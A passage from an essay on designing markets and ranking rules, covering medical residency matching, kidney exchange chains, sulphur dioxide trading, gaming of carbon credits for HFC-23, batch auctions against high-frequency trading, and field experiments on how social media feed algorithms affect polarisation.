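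Clearinghouses that produce stable matches seem much more likely to last. In *The Economist as Engineer*, Roth (2002) lists nine stable clearinghouses or groups of them, for professions such as medicine and law and for American sororities. All were still running, although lawyers in British Columbia had dropped out of theirs. Of the seven unstable ones, five had collapsed, and the other two were small, each serving a single medical school.

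The clearinghouse in Newcastle, England, was one of the failures. It multiplied the rank each side gave the other and matched the pairs with the lowest products first. A hospital and a doctor who ranked each other fourth scored 16, so the hospital could instead be matched with its fifteenth choice if that doctor had ranked it first, for a score of 15. Pairs like the one that scored 16 therefore had a reason to reach a private deal before the match.

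Edinburgh's stable clearinghouse succeeded, but Edinburgh and Newcastle differed in more than their matching procedures, so Kagel and Roth compared the two procedures in a laboratory. Six people played employers and six played workers, and each earned between $4 and $16 for a match, minus $1 or $2 for matching early. After some practice without a clearinghouse, the twelve players together were losing about $8 per market to early deals, out of a possible $24. The experimenters then added a clearinghouse for anyone who had waited. Early deals became less common under Edinburgh's procedure but not under Newcastle's. A laboratory game with twelve players and small payments is very different from a hospital system, but the two groups differed only in the clearinghouse procedure they used.

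### The economist as engineer

Roth compares designing markets to building bridges. A simple model with gravity and perfectly rigid beams explains the principle of a suspension bridge, but an engineer also has to deal with wind, soil and metal, often by testing models because no formula covers them.

Couples were one such complication for the Match. As more women entered medical schools, more students graduated alongside a spouse and wanted two jobs in the same city. At first the clearinghouse asked each couple to name a "leading member", matched that person, and then looked for a job nearby for the other. Many couples made private arrangements instead, and came back when a later rule let them rank pairs of jobs. But when couples rank pairs of jobs, a stable matching may not exist, and none of the guarantees proved for simple matching markets strictly applies.

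In 1995, during a crisis of confidence among students, the Match's board asked Roth to direct a new design. Using computation, Roth and Elliott Peranson found that stable matchings could reliably be expected as long as couples were a small share of applicants. Theorists didn't begin to explain why until 2013. According to Roth, the new algorithm has run without incident since the late 1990s. In 2023, about 48,000 applicants, including 1,239 couples, registered for some 40,000 positions.

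Medical administrators hoped that the algorithm would send more doctors to rural hospitals, but a theorem rules this out. A hospital with unfilled posts in one stable matching gets exactly the same doctors in every other stable matching. The only way to send it more doctors is to change what doctors want or give up stability.

The race has also started again in applications and interviews, which the matching algorithm does not cover. Electronic forms make it easy to apply to many hospitals, and each student who sends more applications gives the others a reason to do the same. Some residency programmes invited more people than they could interview and gave the slots to whoever replied first. Many specialties now let applicants send a limited number of signals of interest. In orthopaedic surgery the limit is 30, and programme directors report that they would not interview even a very attractive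 candidate who hadn't sent them a signal. The limit on signals therefore works as a soft cap on applications. Roth describes this evidence as still largely anecdotal.

### Kidney exchange

The designers of kidney exchanges had to enable trades that the old arrangements had ruled out. Almost 90,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor, and in 2022 about 8,800 of those on the list died or became too sick for a transplant. Many patients have a relative who would give them a kidney but is medically incompatible, and hospitals used to send these relatives home. Almost every country bans payments to donors. In an exchange, two of these patient-relative pairs swap, and each patient gets a kidney from the other's relative.

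A donor might back out once their own patient had a kidney, so surgeons initially insisted on operating on everybody at the same time. This took four operating teams for two pairs and six for three, often at hospitals that had to reschedule other surgery to take part. Roth and colleagues worked with surgeons on an alternative, a chain that starts with someone willing to donate to a stranger. That donor's kidney goes to the first pair's patient, the first pair's donor gives to the second pair's patient, and so on. Every pair receives a kidney before giving one, so if a donor backs out, the chain ends but no pair has given a kidney without getting one. The operations therefore don't have to be simultaneous, and chains can be long.

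By Roth's account, American surgeons carried out the first kidney exchange in 2001. They now perform well over a thousand exchange transplants a year, most of them in non-simultaneous chains. New England's exchange programme never adopted these chains, and it stopped organising exchanges in 2011 after 83 transplants.

Kidney exchange has greatly helped the patients who receive transplants through it, but the gains are small relative to the shortage of kidneys. As late as 2014, more than 60% of American exchange transplants were arranged within individual hospitals, rather than through the single national pool of patient-donor pairs that theory recommends. Coordinating with another hospital meant negotiating over surgery dates, shipping and bills, which the matching model leaves out. Germany and Brazil still banned even domestic exchange in 2023.

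### A cap on sulphur dioxide

In the 1980s American regulators limited pollution mostly by fixing emission rates or telling power plants which equipment to install. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 instead set a national cap on power plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. From 2000 the cap was 8.95 million tons a year for about 3,200 generating units. The government gave out allowances to emit one ton each, which owners could trade or save. If one plant can cut a ton for $100 and another for $500, the second can pay the first $300 to make the cut. Both gain, total emissions stay the same, and the regulator doesn't need to know either plant's costs.

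Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that power plants' SO2 emissions fell 36% between 1990 and 2004, even though the plants generated 25% more electricity from coal. Monitors measured emissions continuously, plants paid a $2,000 fine for each ton they emitted without an allowance, and nearly all complied. Estimates of the cost savings range from 15% to 90%, depending on which conventional regulation is used for comparison.

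Some of this success was luck. Railway deregulation had made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest, which accounts for about a third of the reductions in the early years. Cheap coal would have lowered the cost of many other policies too, although a rule requiring every plant to install the same equipment might have kept owners from taking advantage of it.

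More than 95% of the programme's estimated benefits came from people breathing fewer fine particles, which was not the benefit its designers had in mind. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than expected. Schmalensee and Stavins cite estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits, against $0.5 billion to $2 billion in costs. These figures strongly supported a lower cap, but the law did not let the Environmental Protection Agency change it.

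In 2005 the agency instead required plants in many eastern states to give up extra allowances for each ton. North Carolina and others sued, arguing that the law requires each state to stop pollution that harms its neighbours' air, wherever allowances are traded. In 2008 a court agreed and struck down the rule, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in one day. Later rules set limits state by state, and by 2012 an allowance sold for 56 cents. The price collapse did not bring the pollution back, since emissions had dropped to 5.1 million tons by 2010, but it largely ended the trading that had kept costs down.

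### Paying to destroy a gas

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), created under the Kyoto Protocol, paid for emission cuts without capping emissions. A project in a developing country earned credits for emitting less than a baseline, an estimate of what it would have emitted otherwise. Polluters in richer countries could buy the credits instead of cutting their own emissions. Monitors can measure a project's actual emissions but can't measure its baseline, because the baseline describes a hypothetical case.

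The trouble was greatest with HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. It warms the climate so strongly that destroying one ton earned 11,700 credits. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tons of refrigerant a year. If it produces HFC-23 equal to 1.5% of that output, it can destroy 150 tons and earn about 1.8 million credits. At 3%, it earns about 3.5 million. Running the factory less efficiently therefore doubles its credits, which are worth far more than destroying the gas costs.

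Regulators anticipated some of this. According to Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, most projects could not claim a waste rate above 3% or credits for more refrigerant than they had made in the baseline years, and new factories could not take part. But regulators announced the programme in 2003 and used data up to 2004 for the baselines, which gave owners time to raise them.

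*Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that factories generated significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. One factory stopped, or nearly stopped, making refrigerant when it reached its annual limit for credits. New Zealand and the European Union soon barred companies in their carbon markets from using these credits.

Russian factories increased their waste gas even more under a sister scheme with weaker oversight. At one plant, waste of another potent gas, SF6, rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9% once the waste could earn credits, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Lambert Schneider estimated that Russian plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many.

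It is less clear whether the CDM projects did harm overall. Munnings and colleagues point out that, because the baselines were cautious, factories also destroyed some gas that earned them nothing. In their middle scenario, 12 factories received credits for 5,926 tons of cuts that never happened and made 5,941 tons of real cuts without credits. This near balance depends on a growth rate suggested by one expert. If emissions without the scheme would have grown more slowly, the scheme added about 8,000 tons to global emissions, and if they would have grown faster, it removed 34,000. I would not give the slow-growth scenario much weight, because it assumes that factories would have installed the destruction equipment anyway, and there is little sign of that.

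A later review, *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024), estimates that 68% of HFC-23 credits, the most notorious kind, represented real reductions. The share was only 16% for SF6, 11% for efficient cookstoves, and below 16% for all the projects combined, which had received credits for almost a billion tons.

Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, compare the HFC-23 emissions that countries report with atmospheric measurements. The two agreed closely for the twenty years up to 2014, including the years when the CDM verified the destruction of nearly 10,000 tons annually. A gap opened in 2015, just as a few developing countries began to report far more destruction. About 14,200 tons reached the air in 2023, at least 11,400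 more than the reports imply. Eastern China alone emitted about 5,600 tons, while China reported 900 for the whole country.

By then every country that reported making HCFC-22 had agreed by treaty to destroy the by-product as far as practicable. Montzka and colleagues cannot yet tell whether countries destroyed less than they reported or whether there is a large unknown source, although a search has found none big enough. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) concludes that countries have not destroyed as much as they reported. If that is right, the CDM paid too much for destruction but did secure it, whereas under the later treaty duty countries often reported destruction that did not happen.

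### Turning research towards cleaner technology

A cap or credit changes what firms do with the technology they have. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous ask whether a temporary policy can permanently change which technologies people invent. In their model the economy uses a clean and a dirty input, and researchers work on whichever promises more profit. The more advanced technology has the larger market and gives researchers more to build on, so it attracts still more research. In simplified form:

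profit from clean research / profit from dirty research = (clean productivity / dirty productivity)^k

with k = (ε − 1)(1 − α). Here ε measures how readily buyers switch between the inputs, and α is the share of machines in production costs.

If ε is 3 and α is one third, k is 4/3. When clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, clean research earns 40% as much, so a subsidy has to multiply its returns by about 2.5 to attract researchers. Once clean technology has caught up, researchers stay without the subsidy. This is the same kind of tipping point as in the example where careful posts earned more as they became more common. A temporary subsidy can still last decades. If clean productivity grows by 2% a year while dirty productivity stays constant, catching up takes 35 years.

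The result also depends on how easily one input replaces the other, measured by the elasticity of substitution, ε. Pollution falls after the subsidy ends only if ε is above 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 here. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, research stays focused on clean technology, but the growing economy keeps using more of the dirty input, and the government has to intervene permanently. Even when ε is above 1.5, the best policy in the model adds a carbon tax, because a research subsidy does little to reduce current emissions.

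Evidence from the car industry supports the model's main ingredients. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studied patents from 80 countries. Firms facing higher tax-inclusive fuel prices patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology. A 10% higher fuel price was associated with roughly 10% more clean patents. Firms with a history of clean patents also tended to produce more of them, as the model predicts. But the study measures patents rather than emissions, and it does not follow a country that ended its support for clean technology and stayed on the clean path.

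The same mechanism can work against a designer. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Barrage and Hémous, 2023) applies a similar model to the American shale gas boom. Cheap gas replaced coal and cut emissions in the short run, but it also made clean research less profitable, which in the model can delay the move to clean energy or prevent it permanently. A policy that favours gas as a bridge fuel could therefore look successful for years while research moved away from clean energy.

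### Stock exchanges that sell speed

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a trader is offering to sell a share at $100.01 when news makes it worth $100.05. The trader rushes to cancel while nine equally fast rivals rush to buy. The cancellation arrives first only one time in ten, so traders who post offers protect themselves by quoting worse prices to everyone.

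In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) examined two assets that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and one in New York. Gaps between their prices typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 milliseconds in 2011, because competition had made traders faster. The profit from each gap hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut the round-trip time for data between the cities from 16 milliseconds to 13.

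Their remedy is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes them together at a single price. In the example, the trader has time to cancel, and rivals who want the share have to outbid one another. Being a tenth of a millisecond faster helps only if the news arrives in the last thousandth of the interval.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, used London Stock Exchange records that include failed orders and so show who lost each race as well as who won. Shares in a typical large company had about one race a minute, and races made up about a fifth of trading volume. They estimate that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%. They also estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets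 worldwide.

Large exchanges have still kept continuous trading as their main system. Cboe runs short periodic auctions in Europe alongside continuous trading. Taiwan's exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until it switched to continuous trading in 2020. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) offers an explanation. American exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they earn their profits largely from selling speed, such as fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. An exchange that introduced batch auctions could win business at first, but if rivals copied it, all of them would lose the income from speed. Batch auctions may well be workable, but exchanges have a financial reason not to adopt them.

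### Verification, common rules and repair

The clearest successes were markets that rewarded outcomes people could check. Hospitals can confirm that a transplant took place, and a smokestack monitor records sulphur emissions regardless of what the owner wants. CDM credits depended partly on a baseline that nobody could observe, and the factories that profited from a high baseline could influence it.

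The rules also covered nearly everybody, or gave people little reason to go around them. The sulphur cap applied to almost every fossil-fuel power plant in the continental United States. The Match keeps its participants largely because a stable result leaves no pair who would both do better by making a private deal. Guidelines are weaker than binding rules. When the job market for new economists began moving towards early offers, many employers told a committee that included Roth that they felt compelled to move early and would not welcome a ban. The American Economic Association settled for suggesting dates. Some professions let applicants back out of an offer they accepted under pressure. This worked for gastroenterologists but proved impractical in orthopaedic surgery, where people felt that applicants could not really change their minds. Partial coverage can be worse than none. California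 freed wholesale electricity prices while still regulating what households paid, and when wholesale prices soared, its utilities came close to bankruptcy.

Finally, the Match's board had the authority to repair its design. Roth compares a marketplace to a house that needs new wiring when its owner buys an electric car. When couples and students lost confidence in the Match's old algorithm, the board commissioned a new one and had it within about a year. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency no such authority over the sulphur cap. When researchers found that the pollution was far deadlier than previously thought, the agency had to improvise, and the market collapsed as a result.

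## Experiments that changed what social media feeds reward

A social media platform can rank posts differently for different users at the same time, so researchers can assign the rankings at random and compare what each group sees, feels and does. Nobody ran the old rule alongside the new one for comparison when Congress capped sulphur dioxide or the Match adopted a new algorithm.

### What engagement ranking favours

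Auditors usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each user and the ten newest from accounts that user followed, then asked the users about every tweet. The tweets selected by the engagement ranking were more emotional and more hostile to the other political side than the newest ones, and left readers feeling worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected.

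Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets that users said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that matched their views. Asking people what they value, as YouTube did, may therefore make a feed less hostile but more one-sided.

More recent audits of X have found similar results. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports 39% more toxic content and 32% more polarising content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Toxic content increased by 80% for left-leaning users but did not change significantly for right-leaning users.

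*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the ragebait finding mentioned earlier, found that the feed favoured posts that conflicted with users' own stated values. One explanation is that people reply to posts they dislike. The researchers suggest that arguments in the replies may be responsible, according to Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026). A model that predicts replies would then count angry replies as a sign of interest. Democrats were shown more of these posts, but the exact reason is unclear, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

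These audits show a skew but not which part of the system causes it. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) points out that a skew could come from the ranking weights, the pool of posts the system considers, or a boost for paying accounts. Adjusting the weights would achieve little if the skew came from the pool.

William Brady and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by writing the ranking rules themselves for an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build feeds. They assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 American election. Compared with a chronological feed, engagement ranking raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, according to Northwestern IPR's *A Detox for Social Media*. The third feed limited the influence of the few users who post the most extreme material. It exposed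 people to less contentious content, and they enjoyed the platform about as much.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest early tests of replacing engagement ranking, which may promote hostility, did not find that the change made people less hostile. Academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran these experiments during the 2020 election, and Meta could not block publication of the results.

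Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. For the treatment group, Facebook demoted everything from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics, including non-political posts. The share of content from like-minded sources fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The treatment group also saw less uncivil language and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation.

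None of the eight attitude measures changed detectably. They included ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. Most of the space left by like-minded sources went to politically neutral sources rather than opposing ones. People also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the demotion.

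Other experiments in the series gave users a chronological feed, removed reshared posts or removed political advertisements, again without a measurable effect on polarisation. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced the time and attention they spent on the platforms.

Ranking may still affect attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, which is enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. They could not rule out smaller effects, and most of those found by later researchers are smaller. Demoting like-minded sources is also an indirect way to reduce hostility, because it removes a cousin's holiday photographs along with a call to jail the other party's leaders.

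### Demoting hostile posts on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a new feed ranking that directly targeted hostile posts. Their browser extension intercepted participants' X feeds, scored the posts with a language model and reordered them before they appeared, so the test didn't require X's cooperation.

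The model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Hostile posts made up a third of the political content in participants' feeds and about a tenth of everything they saw.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants. After three days with feeds unchanged, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group. At the end, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to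 roughly three years of the long-run rise in partisan hostility in the United States.

The two results support each other, and about three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so few were likely to have guessed what answers the researchers wanted. But the estimates are imprecise, with plausible values for the warming effect ranging from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The effects were also oddly similar in size, given that the extension removed 91% of hostile posts in one experiment and added only 23% in the other. The added posts may have had more influence because they always agreed with the participant's politics, or the similarity may be a coincidence.

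Participants felt less angry and sad while scrolling through the cleaner feed, but this difference had disappeared by the survey taken the day after the extension stopped. Because that survey came so soon, nobody knows how long the change in feelings about political parties lasted.

Platforms will also want to know how a cleaner feed affects engagement. In the 2024 preprint, the differences in time spent, likes and reposts were too small to distinguish from chance. The Decoder, covering the version later published in *Science*, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

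### Bridging ranking and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Besides demoting hostile posts, a feed can use bridging ranking, which promotes posts that show signs of appealing to people across a political divide or helping them understand each other. Suppose one post would interest 90% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans, and another would interest half of each. If the population is split evenly between the parties, an engagement rule ranks the first post higher because it interests 55% of all readers, compared with 50% for the second. A simple bridging rule could score each post by the percentage interested in the less interested party, which would rank the second post higher, 50 to 20. Other versions rank posts by qualities in their text, such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.

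In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) compared five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, three of which they chose through a competition. Like Piccardi and colleagues, they used a browser extension, which worked on all three platforms at once for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, each of whom saw either the platforms' normal ranking or one of the five alternatives.

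| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | About −0.02, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defy expectations | Fell, not significant |
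| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Fell, not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because participants felt cooler towards their own party, which some designers would not consider progress. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, but the researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

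The effect is probably real but small. The researchers had committed in advance to pooling the five rankings, all five estimates were in the same direction, and the size is similar to what Piccardi and colleagues found. An effect this small could still be a fluke, especially as polarisation was one of ten main outcomes and the result only just reached statistical significance.

The comparison between rankings is less certain. Moving constructive posts up had no measurable effect unless toxic ones also moved down, so Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility* rates the evidence for promoting civil posts alone as "limited to a single null result". But Stray and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the versions with and without demoting toxic posts. Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to the two-party example above, also had no significant effect on polarisation.

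Time on Facebook fell by 22 seconds a day and time on Reddit by 12, while time on X rose by 19. If X's own ranking already maximised the time people spend there, a change designed for another purpose should not have increased it. The rise is hard to reconcile with the drop that The Decoder reports for the *Science* study, although the two experiments changed feeds in different ways. Both effects are small, so a platform might be able to accept such a change, though it might not choose to.

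Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings. News is often unpleasant, and both rankings added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. The "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranking caused no significant drop in reported experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

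Bridging algorithms can also mislead people about what others post. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking made people overestimate how commonly others post moralised and emotional political content, and this made them more willing to post it themselves. A bridging algorithm reduced such content, but people then underestimated how common some of it was.

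### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Most of these experiments modified an algorithm that participants had already been using, often for years. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also studied people who had been avoiding the platform's algorithm. In 2023 X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which was the default. Of the 4,965 American users in the study, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85% said they had mostly or always complied.

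This created two experiments. In one, about 1,200 people who had used the chronological feed either stayed on it or switched to the algorithmic feed. In the other, about 3,800 people who had used the algorithmic feed either stayed on it or switched it off. The table shows how those who switched differed from those who stayed, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
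|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching off are. When the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events, switching on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The estimate for switching off was 0.02, also in a conservative direction. The switching-off experiment had three times as many people, so a full reversal of the 0.12 shift would have been hard to miss.

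The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. It seems to have shifted opinions mainly among Republicans and independents and hardly at all among Democrats, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

The researchers compared the contents of participants' algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 15% to 17% and the share of posts by political activists from 22% to 27%, but cut news organisations' share from 27% to 11%. It therefore changed who supplied political information more than the balance between left and right.

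### What remains after the algorithm is gone

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because people follow accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following those accounts after it is switched off. They collected lists of the accounts 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on were more likely to follow conservative activists. People who had switched it off followed much the same kinds of account as those who had kept it on.

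They also examined the chronological feeds that participants had, or would have had, at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Seven weeks of algorithmic ranking had therefore changed what people would see on a chronological feed.

A few accounts that a user follows because of an algorithmic feed can still supply much of what they see after the platform returns to a chronological one. Suppose a user follows 20 accounts that each post once a day, then discovers and follows five activists through the algorithm who each post four times a day. If the platform goes back to a chronological feed, the activists supply half of it.

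This could explain why the chronological feed had no measurable effect on attitudes in the 2020 Meta experiment. Participants may have kept the accounts that years of algorithmic ranking had led them to follow, so the test measured the effect of removing the algorithm from people it had already influenced, rather than its original effect on them. Gauthier and colleagues note that political polarisation did fall in a 2018 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook altogether, losing access to the accounts they followed as well as the ranking.

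However, the X study's evidence for persistence comes from comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study began. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and used X more for news. The results held up after adjusting for these differences, but the researchers acknowledge that people who take the trouble to avoid an algorithm may also react to it differently. Nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again, and a follow-up that did this would provide much better evidence.

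If the explanation is right, a designer who wants to undo a past ranking must also deal with the follow lists. A platform could ask users to review accounts they began following under the old rule, although none of these experiments tested that. It could also rank posts by their content, regardless of who wrote them. Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile posts even from accounts that participants followed, which may be why their change affected long-standing users when a chronological feed did not.

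Persistence could also help a designer. If a temporary ranking led people to follow careful authors, some of the benefit might outlast the ranking, much as a short bonus started a lasting change in the earlier example, where careful posts became more rewarding as they spread. Gauthier and colleagues show that people follow accounts an algorithm promotes, but their results do not establish that people would follow careful authors as readily as activists.

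### Six redesigns with simulated users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, argue that social media's problems have deeper causes than how feeds rank posts. They built a small artificial platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a personality drawn from an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a user could post about a news item, repost something or follow someone.

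The simulated platform soon developed familiar problems. About 92% of the links between party members were within the same party, a figure converted from the researchers' index of segregation. The top tenth of users had 75% to 80% of all followers. More partisan users also had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11 and almost vanished in one of the five runs.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six redesigns:

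- **A chronological feed** spread attention much more evenly. The most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203. But the advantage of partisan users grew, perhaps because extreme posts stand out more in a neutral feed.
- **Showing less of what was already popular** also spread attention more evenly, but less so, and had no measurable effect on segregation or on the advantage of partisan users.
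- **Showing more posts from the other party** changed very little, because users kept engaging with their own side.
- **Bridging ranking** was the only redesign that substantially reduced the advantage of partisan users. It also cut links within the same party from about 92% to 87%, but it concentrated attention slightly more, on a narrow set of high-scoring posts.
- **Hiding follower and repost counts** led users to follow and repost a little more, with little other effect.
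- **Hiding users' biographies** made little difference.

Larooij and Törnberg attribute these results to how the network grows. When someone reposts a message, their followers discover its author, and some begin to follow that author. If people repost what provokes them, provocative authors gain followers, who then spread their later posts further. Changing the ranking leaves this loop in place, so Larooij and Törnberg conclude that improvement may require rethinking how people interact and become visible on these platforms.

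The X experiment partly supports this argument, since it suggests that a ranking rule's effects persist through people's follow lists after the rule changes. But the algorithm also changed whom people followed, so the network may preserve these effects without being their original cause.

The simulation is weak evidence that these problems arise without algorithmic ranking, because half of each timeline in the basic version was heavily reposted messages from accounts the user did not follow, which is a simple form of engagement ranking. The chronological version is a better test. It still produced segregation and partisan advantage, which fits the argument, but attention was much less concentrated.

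A stronger redesign of the simulated feed might have done more than those Larooij and Törnberg tested. The four that altered the feed affected only the five posts in each timeline from accounts the user did not follow, while the browser extensions in the field experiments could also reorder posts from accounts that people did follow. Larooij and Törnberg nonetheless describe their redesigns as more extreme than any real platform would adopt, and so as an upper limit on what such changes could achieve.

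It is also unclear how closely language models resemble people on social media. A model told to play a Republican or a Democrat may exaggerate the part, which would produce segregation whatever the platform's design. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns on the basic platform with two other language models, but those could share the same bias. The researchers warn that such models are black boxes with their own biases, and present their findings as a starting point.

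In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with people in an earlier experiment. When they added news posts to the feeds of 13,835 simulated users, engagement with news rose by a similar amount per added post as it had among people. This is encouraging for simulating simple reactions to a feed, but the comparison does not test how networks grow over thousands of steps.

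Another result from the same simulation looks less human. With two news posts at random positions in a feed of 40 posts, about 8% of the simulated users' actions involved news. With the news posts at the top, the share rose to 41%. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but Li and colleagues did not compare this increase with human behaviour. They recommend using simulations to choose which ideas to try on people first, and that seems the right use of simulation for the six redesigns as well.

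### When one user's feed changes and when everyone's does

The field experiments used real people but changed the feeds of individuals scattered across huge platforms. Suppose a post reaches 10,000 readers and an experiment hides it from five of them. The post's author loses 0.05% of the audience and has no reason to write differently. Because the rewards for posting barely change, the experiment can measure how a ranking affects readers, but not whether the ranking would change which kinds of posts spread and get imitated.

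Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger than they measured if everyone's feed changed. They cite evidence that less polarised users share less polarising material, so calming one person's feed would also improve other people's. Journalists, politicians and other prominent authors might also adapt to a rule that rewarded constructive posts. In addition, the extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.

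But bridging might have less effect across a whole platform than it did in the experiments. Authors could learn to imitate the signals that a bridging model uses, which would make its scores less informative. They had no reason to do this for an extension that a few thousand people used. Good posts may also be in limited supply. An experiment can show each participant the best available bridging posts, but if a platform did so for everyone, a few authors might receive most of the attention, as in the simulation.

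The participants were not typical either. Piccardi and colleagues required that at least 5% of a person's feed concern politics or social issues, and Gauthier and colleagues recruited only active users, noting that the effects are probably smaller for people who rarely visit. Participants in the X study also had a financial reason to stay on a feed they disliked, while ordinary users could leave. Six months was probably long enough for readers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge to get used to their new feeds, since industry experience suggests that this takes about three months. It may not be long enough for authors to change what they write, even if the new rule applied to all their readers.

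A platform could learn more by testing each ranking rule on whole communities, such as separate language groups or cities, so that most of an author's readers had the same rule. Authors would gain or lose readers under the new rule, and researchers could track what those authors posted as well as how readers reacted. Independent researchers with a browser extension cannot easily do this, because they would have to recruit nearly everyone in a community.

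## How creators, users and algorithms respond to a redesign

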